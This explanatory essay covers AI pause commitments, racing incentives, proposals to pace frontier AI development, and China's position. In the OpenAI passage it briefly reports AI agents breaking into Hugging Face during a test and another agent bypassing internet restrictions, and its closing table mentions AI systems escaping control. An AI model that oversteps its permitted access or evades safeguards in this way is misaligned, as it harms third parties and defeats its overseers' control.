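People who can't settle the argument now can still agree in advance on triggers for action, as several AI companies have done for their own models. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

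A simple example shows the pressure behind this change. Suppose two rival companies each get 3 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Whatever the other company does, each gets 1 more by racing than by pausing, so both race and end up with 1 instead of 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the same comparison.

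The companies can avoid racing if each pauses only for as long as it can see that the other has paused too. Neither can then race while the other pauses, so they are choosing between both pausing, with a payoff of 3 each, and both racing, with a payoff of 1 each. But each has to be able to check what the other is doing, and getting every company to pause becomes harder as more join the race. If six companies must all pause, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all six will is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

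Anthropic had a reasonable argument for its new policy, because a careful company that stops alone may give the lead to a careless one. But the policy allows Anthropic to continue when the race is close, which is when people most want a company to pause.

OpenAI has paused training despite competition. In July 2026, its agents broke into the website Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, and its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reported that another agent got past its restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that gave them access to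 tools. So a company can stop alone for a few weeks, at least after an embarrassing failure. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

Anthropic also paused, though it had not had an incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his remark that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable.

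Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training begin. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. The post concedes one good piece of evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already mentioned it in October in its filing to sell shares to the public, where a false statement could have brought legal trouble.

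In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a shared limit for AI companies, based on how accurately their models predict the next piece of a text. Companies would agree not to exceed a set score until they could monitor their models well enough, according to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Such a score is much more precise than a promise to stop when AI becomes "dangerous". But Pachocki accepts that better reasoning methods can make a model more capable without changing its score, so a company could stay within the limit and still build something dangerous. He didn't name a first threshold, and no company has made a binding agreement to use one.

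### Slowing down on purpose

Other people wanted to slow AI down without waiting for a threshold. In March 2023, Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and many others signed a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru replied that the signatories were ignoring the harm AI was already doing. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety reported that more than 50,000 people had signed a stronger letter, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported building it.

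On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a more cautious statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, company heads and chief scientists were among the first to sign. Mowshowitz supported the request, and noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare the means of slowing down but weren't yet asking anyone to do so.

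That makes the letter easier to support, since a brake has few drawbacks until someone uses it. The signatories didn't say who should be able to use it, or when. The US government had already shown that it could delay individual products. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. But holding back one company's product doesn't slow research at other companies.

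Amodei went further on 12 September. In June he had asked the government to make safety tests compulsory, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, now argued that companies had to slow the rate at which they made AI more capable. He thought AI was starting to help build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed him. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan:

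1. Each company gives a permanent team of outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China, while keeping their export controls on advanced chips.

The evaluators would help with the prisoner's dilemma by letting a company check whether its rivals had slowed down. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

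Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment. That depends on how much they can learn from the models they already have, and Amodei believes they can still learn a great deal. If the important failures appear only in more capable systems, a delay would postpone the research needed to prevent the danger along with the danger itself. Narayanan and Kapoor would see less point in a delay because they think most of the risk comes from how people use AI, not from how fast laboratories develop it.

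Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). This is a fair reply to the claim that companies never put safety first. But a company has less reason to delay when the harm would fall mostly on people who aren't its customers, and one company that refuses to wait can endanger everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse.

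President Trump also refused, saying in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*. A few days later he and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee on safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It attracted both Amodei and Zuckerberg because it didn't require signatories to slow down.

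Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for legislation instead. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, tests and audits; permanent outside evaluators; limits on using AI to build its own successors; and a way to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. He still opposed stopping AI development altogether. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that, a few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI may become.

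Mowshowitz criticised Amodei for asking too little. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will start a "race to the top" in which companies compete to be safe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replied that a company has to stay near the front to set that example, and that staying there pushes its rivals to build superintelligence sooner.

### Whether China would overtake

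Amodei and Trump both worry about losing the lead to China, so the case for slowing down depends partly on how much Chinese companies rely on American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies so closely. They train their models on the output of American models, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets.

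If American companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait roughly that much longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. A limit on computing power would shrink the lead more. Suppose each year of progress takes four times as much computing power as the last, which means the requirement doubles every six months. A company that permanently gives up half its computing power then falls back by six months and afterwards advances at its old rate.

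By ChinaTalk's figures, six months is nearly the whole American lead. The United States would stay ahead only if China also slowed down because it had no new American advances to follow. ChinaTalk thinks China probably would slow down, but nobody has tested this. If Chinese companies kept releasing better models at the same rate during an American slowdown, that would be strong evidence against the United States slowing down alone.

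An agreement between the United States and China would depend less on such estimates. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can't build a society where they keep real control alongside AI unless rival powers have a stable security arrangement. In September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which both can use without settling whether AI is a normal technology.

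### What everyone could accept

Some measures are useful on both views of AI, while others help on one view and do harm on the other.

| Measure | If AI is a normal technology | If AI may soon improve itself rapidly |
|---|---|---|
| Safety disclosures, outside audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Governments learn which harms are real | Companies find it harder to hide a sudden advance |
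| Better security for software, hospitals and power grids | Criminals do less damage | AI systems that escape control do less damage |
| No independent AI control of critical systems | Ordinary faults cause fewer accidents | A misaligned system has less power |
| Open release of the most capable models | More people can compete and defend themselves | Nobody can recall a model that proves dangerous |
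| Compulsory licences or waiting periods | Large companies gain power and benefits come later | Safety researchers have time to catch up |

Even people who oppose slowing down can accept audits, since Trump and Zuckerberg both supported an accord that includes them. The disagreement is about whether the law should require audits. Voluntary audits leave out any company that refuses, so they may miss the developers that most need checking. A legal requirement to report serious incidents would fix this while barely restricting anyone's freedom, and both Amodei and the joint statement call for more disclosure of this kind.

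No version of a compulsory waiting period would satisfy everyone. People who think AI is a normal technology see it as a restriction based on a belief they reject, and a shorter wait may give safety researchers too little time while still annoying everyone else. A legislature that has to decide anyway could make the law expire after two years and have evaluators report what they found during each wait. If every wait had a 20% chance of revealing a serious fault, the chance that ten in a row would reveal none is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Ten such waits would therefore be a good reason to let the law lapse, whereas the legislature should renew it if the waits revealed several serious faults.

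A legislature can't run the same trial with open-weight models, because once someone has published a model, people keep their copies even if the law changes. The two sides disagree less in practice than in principle. According to Willison, Anthropic says it has never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and Alexander and his colleagues expect company models to become dangerous well before open ones do. But if tests showed that a particular model could help people cause a catastrophe, a government would have to allow or forbid its release. Delaying the release by six months would give defenders time to prepare, but it wouldn't satisfy people who think nobody could control the model, and people who think AI is a normal technology would still see the delay as favouring large companies.
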